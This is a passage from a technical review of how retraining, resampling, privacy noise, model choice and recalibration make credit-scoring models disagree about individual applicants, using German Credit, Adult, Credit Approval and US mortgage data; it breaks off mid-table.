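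The two results for removing a record also look inconsistent. More models give more chances for disagreement, so the 100 retrained networks should have produced a larger share of conflicts than a draw of 24. They did on Adult, with 10% against 6.3%, but on German Credit the smaller draw's share was nearly four times as large. This is probably because Black and Fredrikson appear to have counted flips over the whole data set, including the training records. Their German Credit network classified all 800 of its training records correctly, and networks trained on almost the same records would presumably agree about them too. If nearly all the flips were among the other 200 people, 7% of the whole data set would be about 70 people, or 35% of those 200. This would matter much less on Adult, where the baseline network was only about three points more accurate on its training data than on new cases.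 The higher German Credit figure is therefore the better guide for new applicants.

German Credit is also a small data set for networks of this size. Black, Leino and Fredrikson turned its 20 variables into 61 inputs and passed them through layers of 128, 64 and 16 units. This network had about 17,000 weights, more than 20 for every training record. The Adult network had about 20,000 weights for some 15,000 records. With so many weights for so few records, many different settings fit the training data perfectly, and the seed determines which one the lender gets.

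The German Credit networks did not predict much either. Calling every borrower a good risk would be about 70% accurate, so 72.9% is a small improvement, and with 200 test cases the margin of error is about six points either way. Black, Leino and Fredrikson themselves treat German Credit as an outlier because of its size. The result shows how unstable a flexible model can become when trained on a thousand records, but a lender with far more data should not expect retrained models to disagree about 57% of its applicants.

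Changing the seed can also change the explanation when the decision stays the same. Black, Leino and Fredrikson ranked the inputs that most influenced each prediction and compared the top five between networks. On German Credit, two networks with different seeds shared only 27% of their top five for the same person, or just over one input, so someone refused by both could get quite different reasons. Two different people scored by the same network shared 20%, so the explanation depended almost as much on the seed as on the applicant. On Adult, the overlap between networks was 83%.

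### Voting, and when to decline

The usual way to reduce this variation is to train several models and take the majority vote of their predictions. With 20 networks per vote, the share of people for whom 24 such votes did not all agree fell from 57% to about 15.5% on German Credit, and from 8.7% to 2.2% on Adult. Close votes still flipped when different networks were used.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson therefore let the system abstain, meaning that it gives no prediction and leaves the case to some other process. Their "selective ensemble" works like this:

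1. Train n networks that differ only in the seed, or only in which training record is missing.
2. Collect each network's prediction for the applicant and count the votes.
3. Work out how often n tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this lopsided, in either direction.
4. If that happens no more than 5% of the time, return the majority's prediction. Otherwise abstain.

An ensemble of ten networks returns a prediction when the vote is 9 to 1, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. It abstains when the vote is 8 to 2, because a coin gives a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The five-network ensembles abstained on everybody, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% chance of occurring with a coin.

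The method comes with a proof. With at least 95% probability for any given person, the ensemble either abstains or gives the answer that most networks from this training process would give. In the experiments, no two of the 24 selective ensembles ever gave opposite predictions for the same person. Here are the costs when the networks differed by seed:

| Networks per ensemble | German Credit: abstained | German Credit: accuracy on the rest | Adult: abstained | Adult: accuracy on the rest |
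|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.1% | 81% | 4.3% | 86% |
| 15 | 20.5% | 80% | 3.2% | 85% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 80% | 2.4% | 85% |

Black, Leino and Fredrikson count each abstention as an error when they report accuracy, so the table divides their figure by the share of people who got a prediction. The same figures show that, with 20 networks, plain majority voting was right about half the time for the people on whom the selective ensemble abstained, in both data sets. The lender therefore gave up almost no predictive value by abstaining on them.

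An abstention does not count as a conflict, so two selective ensembles that never make opposite predictions can still treat someone differently if one refuses the person and the other abstains. If each ensemble abstains on at most a share β of people, the proof limits the share they treat differently in any way to 2(0.05 + β). With 20 networks, this limit is 43% on German Credit and 15% on Adult, though the real shares may be much lower.

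Abstention rates also differed between groups. On Adult, ensembles of 20 networks abstained on 3.0% of men and 1.3% of women. On German Credit, they abstained on 20.5% of younger borrowers and 13.0% of older ones. A single network was ten percentage points less accurate for younger borrowers, and counting abstentions as errors widens the gap to about 15 points. The test set is small, so this could be partly chance. When the networks differed by a missing record instead of a random seed, ensembles of 20 abstained slightly more often on older borrowers.

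### Resampling the training data

Cooper and colleagues used the bootstrap, which changes the training data much more than leaving out one record does, whereas a new seed doesn't change them at all. They set aside 20% to 30% of the people as a test set and drew 101 training sets from the rest. They trained one model on each and compared the 101 predictions for every person in the test set. They repeated this with ten different splits into training and test data, and the results barely changed.

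The Adult experiments used a common version of the data set that leaves out records with missing values, which has 30,162 records. The main examples are random forests, which combine many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Most people had a self-consistency (the probability that two models from the same process agree) above 0.9, meaning that at least 96 of the 101 models gave the same prediction. Adult looks stable compared with COMPAS, the criminal-records data set, where about half of the people were below 0.7 and nearly a quarter were close to the minimum of 0.5.

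Predictions for men in Adult were less consistent than predictions for women. With 101 models, self-consistency can take 51 values. For each value, Cooper and colleagues found the shares of men and women at or below it, then averaged the differences between the two shares. The average difference was 12.7 percentage points on Adult, compared with 0.7 points between racial groups on COMPAS.

The $50,000 threshold probably explains much of this, since predicting a low income is correct for most women. The networks of Black, Leino and Fredrikson were 92.3% accurate for women and 80.4% for men. At these error rates, two networks can disagree, on average, on at most about 14% of women and 32% of men. This consistency doesn't always benefit women, since all 101 models may wrongly predict a low income for a woman who earns $80,000.

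### Declining below a threshold of agreement

Cooper and colleagues also propose voting with abstention, but with a different test for when to abstain. In what they call simple ensembling, the lender trains 101 models, each on its own bootstrapped training set, and calculates an applicant's self-consistency from their predictions. The system returns the majority's prediction if self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum and abstains otherwise. They used a minimum of 0.75 in their experiments and say that the right value depends on the task.

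A minimum self-consistency of 0.75 requires a majority of 86% of the votes, which is more than readers may expect. If the 101 models split 87 to 14, self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 87 × 14)/(101 × 100) = 0.759, which is enough. If they split 86 to 15, it is 0.745, and the system abstains.

On Adult, single random forests were wrong about 17% of the time on average. The simple ensemble was wrong on 8% of the people for whom it gave a prediction. On those it declined, the error was close to 40%, not far from guessing. If the 17% is a mixture of these two rates, the ensemble declined around a quarter of people, though the true share may be slightly lower because voting itself improves accuracy a little. This is about ten times the share that the 20-network selective ensembles declined, partly because resampling changes the training data much more than a new seed does and partly because the rule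 is stricter.

The error among the remaining people is low largely because of selection. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the ensemble moves the people with the most variable predictions into a separate group, error will generally be higher in that group and lower among the rest. A lender still has to decide on the people in the separate group. Abstaining helps if its staff can judge them correctly more than 60% of the time, but the Adult data can't show whether they would.

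The simple ensemble abstained more often for men than for women, as one would expect, since predictions for men were less consistent. Cooper and colleagues defend uneven abstention, saying that sending more cases to another process is arguably better than making worse and more arbitrary predictions for one group. They add that they rarely saw such uneven consistency on other data sets. In lending, whether abstention helps men would depend on whether the other process is fast and competent or in practice only delays a refusal.

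Their second version, super ensembling, replaces each of the 101 voters with a majority vote among models trained on further samples of that voter's training set. This initial vote smooths out some of the variation, so the 101 voters agree more often and the system abstains on fewer people. It also abstained on men and women at more similar rates, and the average difference in consistency between them was 1.4 points, compared with 6.3 for simple ensembling. But the error among people who got a prediction was 14%, since the system was now deciding many of the hard cases that simple ensembling had abstained on.

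Cooper and colleagues prove that abstention can only raise self-consistency, but they count an abstention as agreeing with both possible predictions. A system that abstained on every applicant would therefore have perfect self-consistency, so the measure means little without the abstention rate.

### Whether a reliable majority can still be arbitrary

Cooper and colleagues object that selective ensembles solve the wrong problem. A selective ensemble tests whether it has correctly identified the majority prediction among all possible models. If 55% of those models would approve an applicant and 45% would refuse, a large enough ensemble can almost certainly identify the majority and will return an approval. That approval is reliable, but in their view still arbitrary, because nearly half of the models that the same process produces would have refused the applicant.

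One can check this by working out how many votes the majority needs under each rule:

| Models voting | Selective ensemble, 5% level | Self-consistency of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | never enough | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 87 |

With ten models the rules are identical, but they differ more as the ensemble grows. With 101 models, the selective ensemble accepts a split of 61 to 40, which has a self-consistency of only 0.52. With 1,001 models, a majority of about 53% would be enough. The objection is therefore correct for large ensembles but much weaker for the ensembles of 10 to 20 networks that Black, Leino and Fredrikson tested.

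In their results, the rule loosens as the ensemble grows. When the ensemble went from 10 to 20 networks, abstentions fell from 29.1% to 16.5% on German Credit and from 4.3% to 2.4% on Adult. The networks came from the same pool of 500 each time, so their underlying agreement was the same. The ensemble abstained on fewer people because the larger vote let it accept narrower majorities.

The objection also applies to super ensembling, though Cooper and colleagues don't develop the point. Suppose 60% of individual models would approve an applicant, and each of the 101 voters is a majority of 101 independent models. About 98% of the voters would then approve, giving a self-consistency of about 0.96. The system would approve the applicant even though 40% of individual models would not. Real voters agree less often, because the models inside each one share a single resampled training set. Even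 so, the first round of voting hides some of the disagreement that the threshold is meant to catch, which is part of why super ensembling abstains less.

Cooper and colleagues raise a more technical problem about unequal error costs. The definition of variance behind selective ensembles compares each model with a "main prediction", the one with the lowest average cost if each vote in turn were the truth. This is the majority's prediction when all errors cost the same, but it may not be when costs differ. In the costs that come with German Credit, calling a bad customer good is five times worse than the reverse. If 15 of 20 models vote "good" and five vote "bad", predicting "good" costs 5 × 5 = 25 and predicting "bad" costs 15 × 1 = 15, so the main prediction is "bad", but a selective ensemble would return "good". A lender could avoid the conflict by giving every model a decision threshold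 that already reflects the costs. Weighting the votes as well would then arguably count the costs twice.

Most of the disagreement is about what should be stable. If a lender always uses the whole ensemble, an applicant with a 55% majority would get the same answer from almost any large ensemble the lender might have built. Chance in training then has little influence on the result, and a selective ensemble is enough. But if the worry is that the data support the decision only weakly, adding more models can't help, because it measures the majority more precisely without making it larger. Requiring 87 of 101 votes does address this worry, but it leaves many more people without a prediction.

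### Group differences that average away

Many fairness studies train a few models, measure how their error rates differ between groups such as men and women, and then present a method for shrinking the difference. Cooper and colleagues conclude that if error rates vary a lot from model to model, part of any measured gap is due to chance. For example, when the typical gap is two points, one model can show a gap of seven and another can show none.

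When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, most gaps in error rates between groups were small. On COMPAS, the average difference in false positive rates between white and non-white people was 2.1 points for individual logistic regressions, 3.0 for simple ensembling and 1.8 for super ensembling. The gap was already small before any abstention, which suggests that averaging was mostly responsible. Individual models, by contrast, had radically different error rates for each group. Cooper and colleagues found close to equal error rates on almost every task they tried, including much larger sets of mortgage applications, without using any method designed to make predictions fairer.

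They name Adult as one of two exceptions. With single random forests, the rate of false negatives (high earners predicted to have low incomes) was 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. Simple ensembling reduced the gap from 6.3 points to 4.1, but super ensembling reduced it only to 5.8. Because the gap persists across so many retrained models, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cooper and colleagues used the corrected version of German Credit and found the groups' error rates statistically indistinguishable. With only 1,000 people in the data, this is weak evidence that the rates are equal. If a test set of 250 people splits into two equal groups with error rates around 25%, chance can produce a gap of more than ten points between them. The comparison could easily miss a real difference of a few points, even after ten splits of the same 1,000 borrowers.

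Even where the average gap is close to zero, a lender that deploys one model gets that model's gap, which may be large. The people it wrongly refuses are not helped by other models that would have erred in the opposite direction. Cooper and colleagues accept this, and recommend ensembles partly because a lender can use an ensemble but not an average over many separate models. They also say that real and reliable violations of fairness standards should still cause concern, but they object that common ways of measuring unfairness can mislead researchers and hide how arbitrary the predictions are.

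Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that unstable fairness results could help a firm evade discrimination law. The firm could train many models and choose one that looks fair on a particular training set but would not treat people fairly in use. A regulator who examined only the chosen model on that data might find nothing wrong.

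## Adding privacy noise to models trained on Credit Approval

Differential privacy deliberately adds random noise to training, whereas random seeds and resampled data introduce chance as a side effect. Kulynych and colleagues measured how this noise affects individual decisions. Their study is the fullest on disagreement between models trained on Credit Approval, a small set of anonymized credit card applications whose labels are probably a bank's own decisions.

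### What the noise hides

A lender's training records contain people's incomes and debts, and a model trained on them can give some of this away. Differential privacy limits the leak. Imagine an outsider who already knows every training record except one. Differential privacy, as *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) describes it, concerns how much more this outsider can learn about the last person. Formally, take two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. A training procedure T satisfies the guarantee if, for every set A of possible models,

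Pr(T(D) in A) ≤ e^ε × Pr(T(D′) in A) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, not the margin that defines the set of good models. A smaller ε requires more noise. If δ is zero and ε is 0.5, training is at most 1.65 times as likely to produce any given model with the person's record in the data as without it. An outsider who is initially 50% sure that the record was in the data can become at most 62% sure. At ε = 2.5, these limits rise to 12 times and 92%.

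### How noise changes an applicant's chances

Output perturbation is the easiest method to analyse. It trains a logistic regression as usual, then adds a random number to each weight. Let t be an applicant's total under the original weights, before the logistic function converts it to a score. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves when t is above zero.

Now add to each weight an independent random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each random number gets multiplied by the applicant's value for that variable, so the applicant's total changes by a sum of independent normal numbers. That sum is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the applicant's squared values. The lender approves if the random part doesn't drag the total below zero, which has probability

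p = Φ(t / (σ‖x‖))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The disagreement for this person is then 4p(1 − p), as before.

The first of the two models in the opening section gives one invented applicant a borderline score of 0.55 and the other a safe score of 0.97.

| Noise σ | Score 0.55: chance of approval | Score 0.55: disagreement | Score 0.97: chance of approval | Score 0.97: disagreement |
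|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.88 | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.99 | 73% | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 1.00 | 62% | 0.94 |

A little noise affects only the borderline applicant, but with enough noise the safe applicant's decision is also close to a coin flip. The effect depends on ‖x‖, the overall size of an applicant's values, as well as on the score. Kulynych and colleagues point out that lower confidence consistently goes with higher disagreement only if the developer has scaled everyone's values to the same overall size. Otherwise, disagreement can be high even for people with confident predictions.

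The noise needed for a given ε is σ = C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where C is the most that one record can move the weights. With C = 0.2 and δ = 0.00001, an ε of 1 requires a σ of about 0.97, and halving ε doubles the noise. C generally shrinks as the data set grows, because each record has less influence on the weights. A lender with millions of customers can therefore offer the same privacy guarantee with much less noise than one with a few hundred.

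### Five thousand models for 164 applications

Kulynych and colleagues trained on 489 applications and tested on 164, which together make up the 653 complete records. The data had 46 input variables after processing, up from 15, presumably because each category became a separate yes/no input. They used logistic regression with objective perturbation, which puts the noise into the quantity that training minimises instead of into the finished weights. The formula above doesn't carry over exactly to this method, so they measured disagreement by retraining. At each of eight privacy levels they trained 5,000 models on identical data, changing only the noise. Five of the levels are shown here:

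| Privacy parameter ε | Mean disagreement | Lowest disagreement for any applicant | Mean AUC | Standard deviation of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

A disagreement of 0.93 for one person means that about 63% of the models decide one way and 37% the other, because 4p(1 − p) = 0.93 gives p = 0.63. Two models drawn at random would differ about that person 46.5% of the time. Even the most predictable of the 164 applicants, with a disagreement of 0.80 at the weakest privacy level, had a split of about 72 to 28. The rule that Cooper and colleagues used on Adult, which requires a majority of about 86%, would have abstained on every applicant.

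### Why the models disagreed so much

These models barely distinguished approved applications from refused ones. Their average AUC ran from 0.52, close to chance, at the strictest privacy level to 0.62 at the loosest. The AUC also varied widely between models. If the AUCs follow roughly a bell curve, about 44% of the models at ε = 0.5 ranked applicants worse than chance, as did about 17% at ε = 2.5. The small test set can't explain this spread, because luck with 164 test applicants would typically move the AUC of a useless model by only about 0.05.

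Models without privacy noise do far better on the same data. In *Machine Assistance for Credit Card Approval?* (2021), a logistic regression reached 85.2% accuracy on the Australian version. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) reports between 66% and 78% for four standard models with default settings, and 85% for the best of the models designed for fairness. On that study's version of the data, even a model that used only the yes/no variable Coster called "prior default" would have an AUC of about 0.87.

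The disagreement figures alone show that the private models were inaccurate. Singh and Castillo proved that models with an average error of e can have a mean disagreement of at most 4e(1 − e), which is 0.51 for models that are 85% accurate. The mean of 0.93 in the table is possible only if average accuracy is no higher than about 64%, and refusing everyone would be about 55% accurate.

The likely cause is that the data set has many variables and few people. The noise disturbs each of the 46 weights, and there are only 489 records to offset it. Kulynych and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but the same method did much less damage on the breast-lump records they also used, which have five inputs and 622 training cases.

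The Credit Approval result therefore provides very little evidence about equally accurate models. It does show what could happen to applicants if a lender trained a private model this way on a few hundred records. The lender would have to use whichever model the noise produced, since picking the most accurate of the 5,000 would break the privacy guarantee.

### Disagreement where accuracy held up

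The breast-lump data, called Mammography, are better evidence. The task is to predict whether a lump is malignant.

| Data and privacy level | Mean AUC | Standard deviation of AUC | Mean disagreement | Median disagreement | 5% of cases are at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval, ε = 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mammography, ε = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
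| Mammography, ε = 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

At ε = 2.5, the Mammography models were good and fairly similar in quality. For half of the patients, at least 99% of the models gave the same prediction, but for one patient in twenty the split was 60 to 40 or closer. Kulynych and colleagues describe a 56-year-old with a malignant tumour. At ε = 2.5, roughly 84% of the models classified the tumour as malignant, a disagreement of about 0.55. At ε = 0.5, 58% did, and the rest classified it as benign.

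Noise could cause disagreement directly, or only by making the models less accurate, in which case a more accurate private method would fix the problem. To separate these effects, Kulynych and colleagues used artificial data with 20,000 test cases, which let them measure accuracy precisely. They found that models of similar accuracy disagreed by different amounts depending on ε. Allowing accuracy to fall one point below the best noise-free model could raise disagreement from 0 to 0.8 for some cases. Better accuracy at the same privacy level will therefore not necessarily make individual decisions more stable.

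The models with the most similar accuracy were 50 neural networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes. At ε of about 2.2, their accuracy averaged 65.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Disagreement averaged 0.11 but was at least 0.81 for 5% of the images. These disagreement figures aren't comparable with the others because Kulynych and colleagues averaged each image's figure over ten yes/no questions, one for each class, and because 50 models give only rough estimates.

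Private training does not always leave accuracy this steady. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that when networks were trained on the same collection of photographs with 500 random seeds, test accuracy often varied much more between seeds with private training than without it. This variation allows "seed hacking", in which a researcher tries many seeds and publishes the best result. The study measured overall accuracy, not conflicts over individual cases, but a lender comparing two private methods would need a larger gap in accuracy than usual before concluding that one is better.

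### Models with exactly the same accuracy

Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-model Fairness*, do compare equally accurate models on Credit Approval, but without privacy noise. They took 442 existing runs of a boosted-tree method from OpenML, a public repository of machine learning experiments. They grouped the runs by accuracy on 69 test applications and looked for conflicts within each group.

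The most accurate models all made identical predictions, but the 36 models with 93% accuracy produced 12 different sets of predictions. Each of these 36 models was correct for 64 of the 69 people, so any two could disagree about ten at most. Ambiguity, measured here as the share of people over whom equally accurate models conflict, rose sharply below the top group. It peaked at between 40% and 90% on the three data sets that Sokol and colleagues studied, Credit Approval, German Credit and Adult. Those peaks come from weaker models, which a lender would have less reason to use.

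The agreement within the top group is less reassuring than it looks. One extra correct answer among 69 people raises accuracy by 1.4 points, so the test can't reliably separate the top group from the next one down. Sokol and colleagues similarly point out that developers may not know when their model falls short of the best available. The runs are also just the ones people happened to upload, and a deliberate search for rival models might find more conflicts.

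Sokol and colleagues also tried approving anyone whom at least one model in a group would approve. This lowered accuracy in nearly every case, by up to 15%.

### How many retrainings an audit needs

Kulynych and colleagues derived their worst-case formula for the number of retrainings from Hoeffding's inequality. With at least 95% probability, the share of m models that approve an applicant is within √(ln 40 / 2m) of the true approval probability p. For 5,000 models, that is 1.9 percentage points. Disagreement changes at most about four times as fast as p, so its maximum error is 0.08.

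To audit k people at once, the paper's formula for the number of models must use ln(40k) instead of ln 40. Keeping the error within 0.08 then takes about 4,800 models for one person, 11,400 for all 164 test applicants and 22,800 for a million people. The 5,000 models trained in the paper guarantee an error of at most 0.12 for all 164 applicants together, which does not change the Credit Approval result.

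The formula also overestimates the error, as Kulynych and colleagues found when they compared it with the actual error in one case. An ordinary normal approximation gives about 600 as the number of retrained models needed for one person. Retraining a logistic regression on a few hundred records takes little compute, so either number is feasible, but even 600 may be too many for large neural networks. Kulynych and colleagues stopped at 50 for their image networks because of the compute required.

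### What publishing the results gives away

A lender that tries to remedy arbitrary decisions by telling applicants how much the models disagree about them could reveal private information, because the disagreement figures depend on the private data too. Suppose a lender uses output perturbation and publishes the share p of its noisy models that would approve each applicant. Anyone who knows σ and the applicant's details can calculate the applicant's total without noise, t = σ‖x‖Φ⁻¹(p). With 46 variables, 46 sufficiently different applicants would in principle be enough to work out all the original weights, so the noise would no longer protect anyone.

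Kulynych and colleagues note that abstention has the same flaw, because the applicant learns something about the training data when the system declines to decide. They suggest adding noise to the disagreement figures as well, but whether this can work well is an open problem. Voting also weakens the privacy guarantee, because by the basic rule for combining private results the values of ε add up. A lender that wants ten voting models and a total ε of 2.5 would have to train each one at 0.25, and on Credit Approval even a single model at 2.5 was close to useless. For now, Kulynych and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement before putting a private model into use, and reconsidering the model if disagreement is high.

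Releasing the models themselves can reveal even more. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, built sets of good decision trees from samples of 100 records, without privacy noise. They then tried to reconstruct the training records from up to 200 of these trees. Reconstruction improved with more trees, and it worked better when the trees' predictions varied widely than when the trees were near copies of the best one.

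Hsu and colleagues distinguish this from revealing whether a particular person was in the data. They prove that changing one of n records barely alters the set of good models, since any model in the old set is also in the new one if the margin grows by 2/n. With a large data set, the released models should therefore look almost the same whether or not a given person was in it. But this protection weakens as n shrinks, and an attacker who can reconstruct individual records also learns who was in the data. A lender with a few hundred records that hands over many alternative models, for instance to satisfy an auditor, could expose the applicants in its training data.

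## Choosing among model types on German Credit and larger loan data

Most experiments so far retrained a single kind of model on data from a few hundred to about 30,000 people. A lender building a scoring system usually tries several kinds and keeps whichever does best, and a large lender has many more records. Trying more kinds of model should produce more disagreement, since a neural network and a logistic regression can separate good risks from bad in different ways. More data should reduce disagreement, because chance in the training sample matters less.

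### Up to twenty models for each data set

Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, ran H2O, a program that builds and tunes many models automatically, on nine public data sets ranging from German Credit, with 1,000 rows, to one with 251,503. On each data set, H2O trained up to 20 models of four kinds: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions. Cavus kept every model whose AUC was at least 95% of the best one's. For each person in a test set, Cavus counted how many of the other models classified that person differently from the best one, using a threshold of 0.5.

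On average, 13.8% of the other models contradicted the best model about people in the rarer outcome class, such as borrowers who defaulted, compared with 6.2% for people in the more common class. On the 0-to-1 disagreement scale, these averages correspond to at most about 0.48 and 0.23. Conflicts clustered near the threshold. The models almost always agreed when their average probability for the predicted outcome was above 0.9. When it was near 0.5, between 50% and 80% of them contradicted the best model.

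Cavus uses "minority" to mean the rarer outcome, not an ethnic group or a sex. Its higher figure is partly to be expected. If a data set has 14 people who repay for every one who defaults, models give most people a low risk of default. Those who repay are then mostly far from the threshold, and a larger share of those who default are near it. People who go on to default are therefore more exposed to the choice of model, but the result doesn't show whether women or ethnic minorities are.

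The 5% margin is wide. The best AUC on German Credit was 0.769, so models with an AUC as low as 0.731 qualify. That is defensible with a test set of 200 borrowers, where chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.04. On the largest data set, the best AUC was 0.856 and models down to 0.813 qualify. Chance can't explain a gap that size there, and a lender would have good reason to reject the weaker model. The margin excluded none of H2O's models on four of the nine data sets, including the largest, so some of the measured conflict is between a better model and a worse one.

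Some of the data sets also have little to do with consumer credit. One records whether bank customers signed up for a savings product after a marketing call, and two record which Polish companies went bankrupt. The averages pool all nine, so they don't show how much the models disagreed on German Credit alone, or whether disagreement falls as data sets grow.

The amount of conflict also depends on the software used to build the models. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared H2O with AutoGluon, another automatic model builder, on 28 data sets. H2O produced fewer good models, but their predictions differed much more from one another, whatever the margin. A developer who used AutoGluon on the same nine data sets might have found less conflict.

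### Why recalibration helps on large data sets and hurts on German Credit

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's scores so that, for example, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. The developer sets some cases aside and fits a curve that maps the model's raw scores to the outcomes in those cases. Cavus tried three methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and beta calibration fits a curve with three. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, with the number of steps determined by the data.

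| Recalibration method | Models contradicting the best one, rarer class | Commoner class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Platt scaling | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| Beta calibration | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.8% | 2.4% |

None of these methods ranks a lower-scoring person above a higher-scoring one. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, recalibration can therefore change decisions only by moving the raw-score cutoff.

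This is why recalibration helps when models are badly calibrated. Suppose model A's scores are accurate, but model B exaggerates risk, so that people it gives a 50% chance of default really have a 30% chance. At a threshold of 0.5, B flags many more people than A does. After recalibration, B also flags people only when their real chance of default reaches about 50%, and most of these disagreements disappear. Cavus found that disagreement fell on five of the larger data sets, which have between 5,910 and 251,503 rows.

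Part of this improvement may matter little to a lender. When defaults are rare, a well-calibrated model gives hardly any applicants more than a 50% chance of defaulting, so recalibrated models can agree because they predict that nearly everyone will repay. A lender that loses more on a default than on turning away a good customer would set a lower cutoff for rejecting applicants, and Cavus did not test whether disagreement falls as much at lower cutoffs.

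On German Credit, disagreement rose. The models were already fairly well calibrated, so their switching points were about right, and the 200 borrowers whom Cavus set aside for recalibration were too few to place them more precisely. If one step of the isotonic staircase covers 20 borrowers, each with a 55% chance of being a good risk, fewer than half of them will turn out good by chance about one time in four. When that happens, the method gives everyone on that step a probability below 0.5, and the model classes them all as bad risks. With 2,000 borrowers on the step, this would practically never happen.

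Each model also gets its own calibration curve. All the curves come from the same 200 people, but the models rank these people differently, so chance variation in the sample can raise one model's switching point and lower another's. Applicants who fall between the old and new switching points may then get conflicting answers. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, which leaves less room for this error. It was also the only method that significantly raised the models' confidence about the rarer class.

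The evidence for the rise is weaker than the explanation for it. Cavus shows the rise in a plot, without giving numbers for German Credit, and reports the same pattern on one other data set, of 1,319 credit card applications. Measured calibration error also rose on both, but this measure is noisy with so few people. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of 5 to 7 percentage points on a test set of 200. Another of the nine data sets has only 1,225 loans, and Cavus does not list it among those where recalibration backfired. Cavus conjectures that recalibration backfires only when the model is already well calibrated and there are too few cases to recalibrate on. How many cases would be enough is an open problem.

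### Changing the settings of one kind of model

Even within one kind of model, a developer must choose settings, such as how many trees to grow or how strongly to penalise complexity. Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025), in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, tried about 500,000 combinations of settings for each of five kinds of model, and fewer for a sixth, across 21 data sets with at least 1,000 rows each. For each kind, they measured the largest share of predictions that any one combination changed from those made with the software's default settings.

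Boosted trees were the least stable, with some combination changing 61.5% of their predictions on average across the data sets. Nearest-neighbour models, which predict the usual outcome among the most similar past cases, were the most stable, at 4.4%. The figures for the other four kinds, including random forests and a penalised logistic regression, were between 14% and 23%.

These figures are not comparable with the discrepancy that Marx and colleagues defined, because the tuning study counted every combination of settings, however inaccurate the resulting model. If the default model is 85% accurate, a version that changes 61.5% of its predictions must be wrong about at least 46.5% of people, and no lender would consider it an alternative. The ranges tested make such failures likely. One penalty for boosted trees ranged from its default of 0 to 1,024, and the learning rate could be as low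 as zero, at which the model learns nothing. Boosted trees also had nine settings to vary, while nearest-neighbour models had one, with 30 possible values.

Cavus and colleagues present their results as a trade-off between accuracy and stability, since tuning boosted trees also brought one of the larger gains in F1, a measure of how well a model finds the rarer class. But their plots suggest that accuracy and stability often go together. When the penalty for boosted trees went above 1, more predictions changed and F1 fell, and very strong penalties had the same effects on logistic regression. A developer who tunes for accuracy would therefore avoid many of the most unstable settings.

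A smaller finding bears more directly on predictive multiplicity. On several data sets, models with the same F1 score differed a lot in how many predictions they changed. Cavus and colleagues chose those data sets because the effect was visible there, so the plots show that it happens but not how often. The four data sets they discuss by name are not credit data.

### Mortgage applications in New York and Texas

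The US government collects records of home mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Cooper and colleagues cleaned the records for 2007 to 2017, more than 140 million in all, and released software that makes them easier to use. They then repeated their bootstrap experiments on the 2017 applications from New York (244,107) and Texas (576,978), each with 18 variables.

These records include people who were turned down, but the label is the lender's decision. Cooper and colleagues counted an application as granted if the lender approved it, even if the applicant didn't take the loan. They counted it as refused if the lender denied it or closed the file as incomplete, and they dropped withdrawn applications. As with Credit Approval, a model trained on this label learns to reproduce lenders' decisions, in this case those of lenders across a whole state.

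A person counts as unsettled in the table if self-consistency across the 101 models was below 0.75, meaning that fewer than about 86% of the models agreed. The figures are rounded and combine the demographic groups that Cooper and colleagues report separately. For German Credit, Cooper and colleagues left out the 310 borrowers whose recorded sex is ambiguous.

| Data set | Records | Logistic regression: unsettled | Logistic regression: error | Decision tree: unsettled | Decision tree: error |
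|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 690 | 21% | 24% | 65% | 32% |
| Taiwanese card customers | 30,000 | 2% | 19% | 58% | 28% |
| Incomes in California | 195,665 | 1% | 22% | 50% | 25% |
| New York mortgages | 244,107 | 2% | 17% | 42% | 20% |
| Texas mortgages | 576,978 | 1% | 15% | 35% | 16% |

With enough data, logistic regression's predictions barely depend on which sample it was trained on. Those of single decision trees still do, even with more than half a million applications. Random forests were about as accurate as logistic regression, with an error of about 18% in New York and 15% in Texas, but their decisions were unsettled for 29% to 36% of people in New York, depending on the group, and 26% to 32% in Texas.

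The instability falls mostly on refusals. Combining the approval rates that Cooper and colleagues report with the unsettled shares gives the following for non-Hispanic applicants in New York, who are the large majority there:

| Kind of model | Refused by a single model, on average | Refused by at least 86% of the models |
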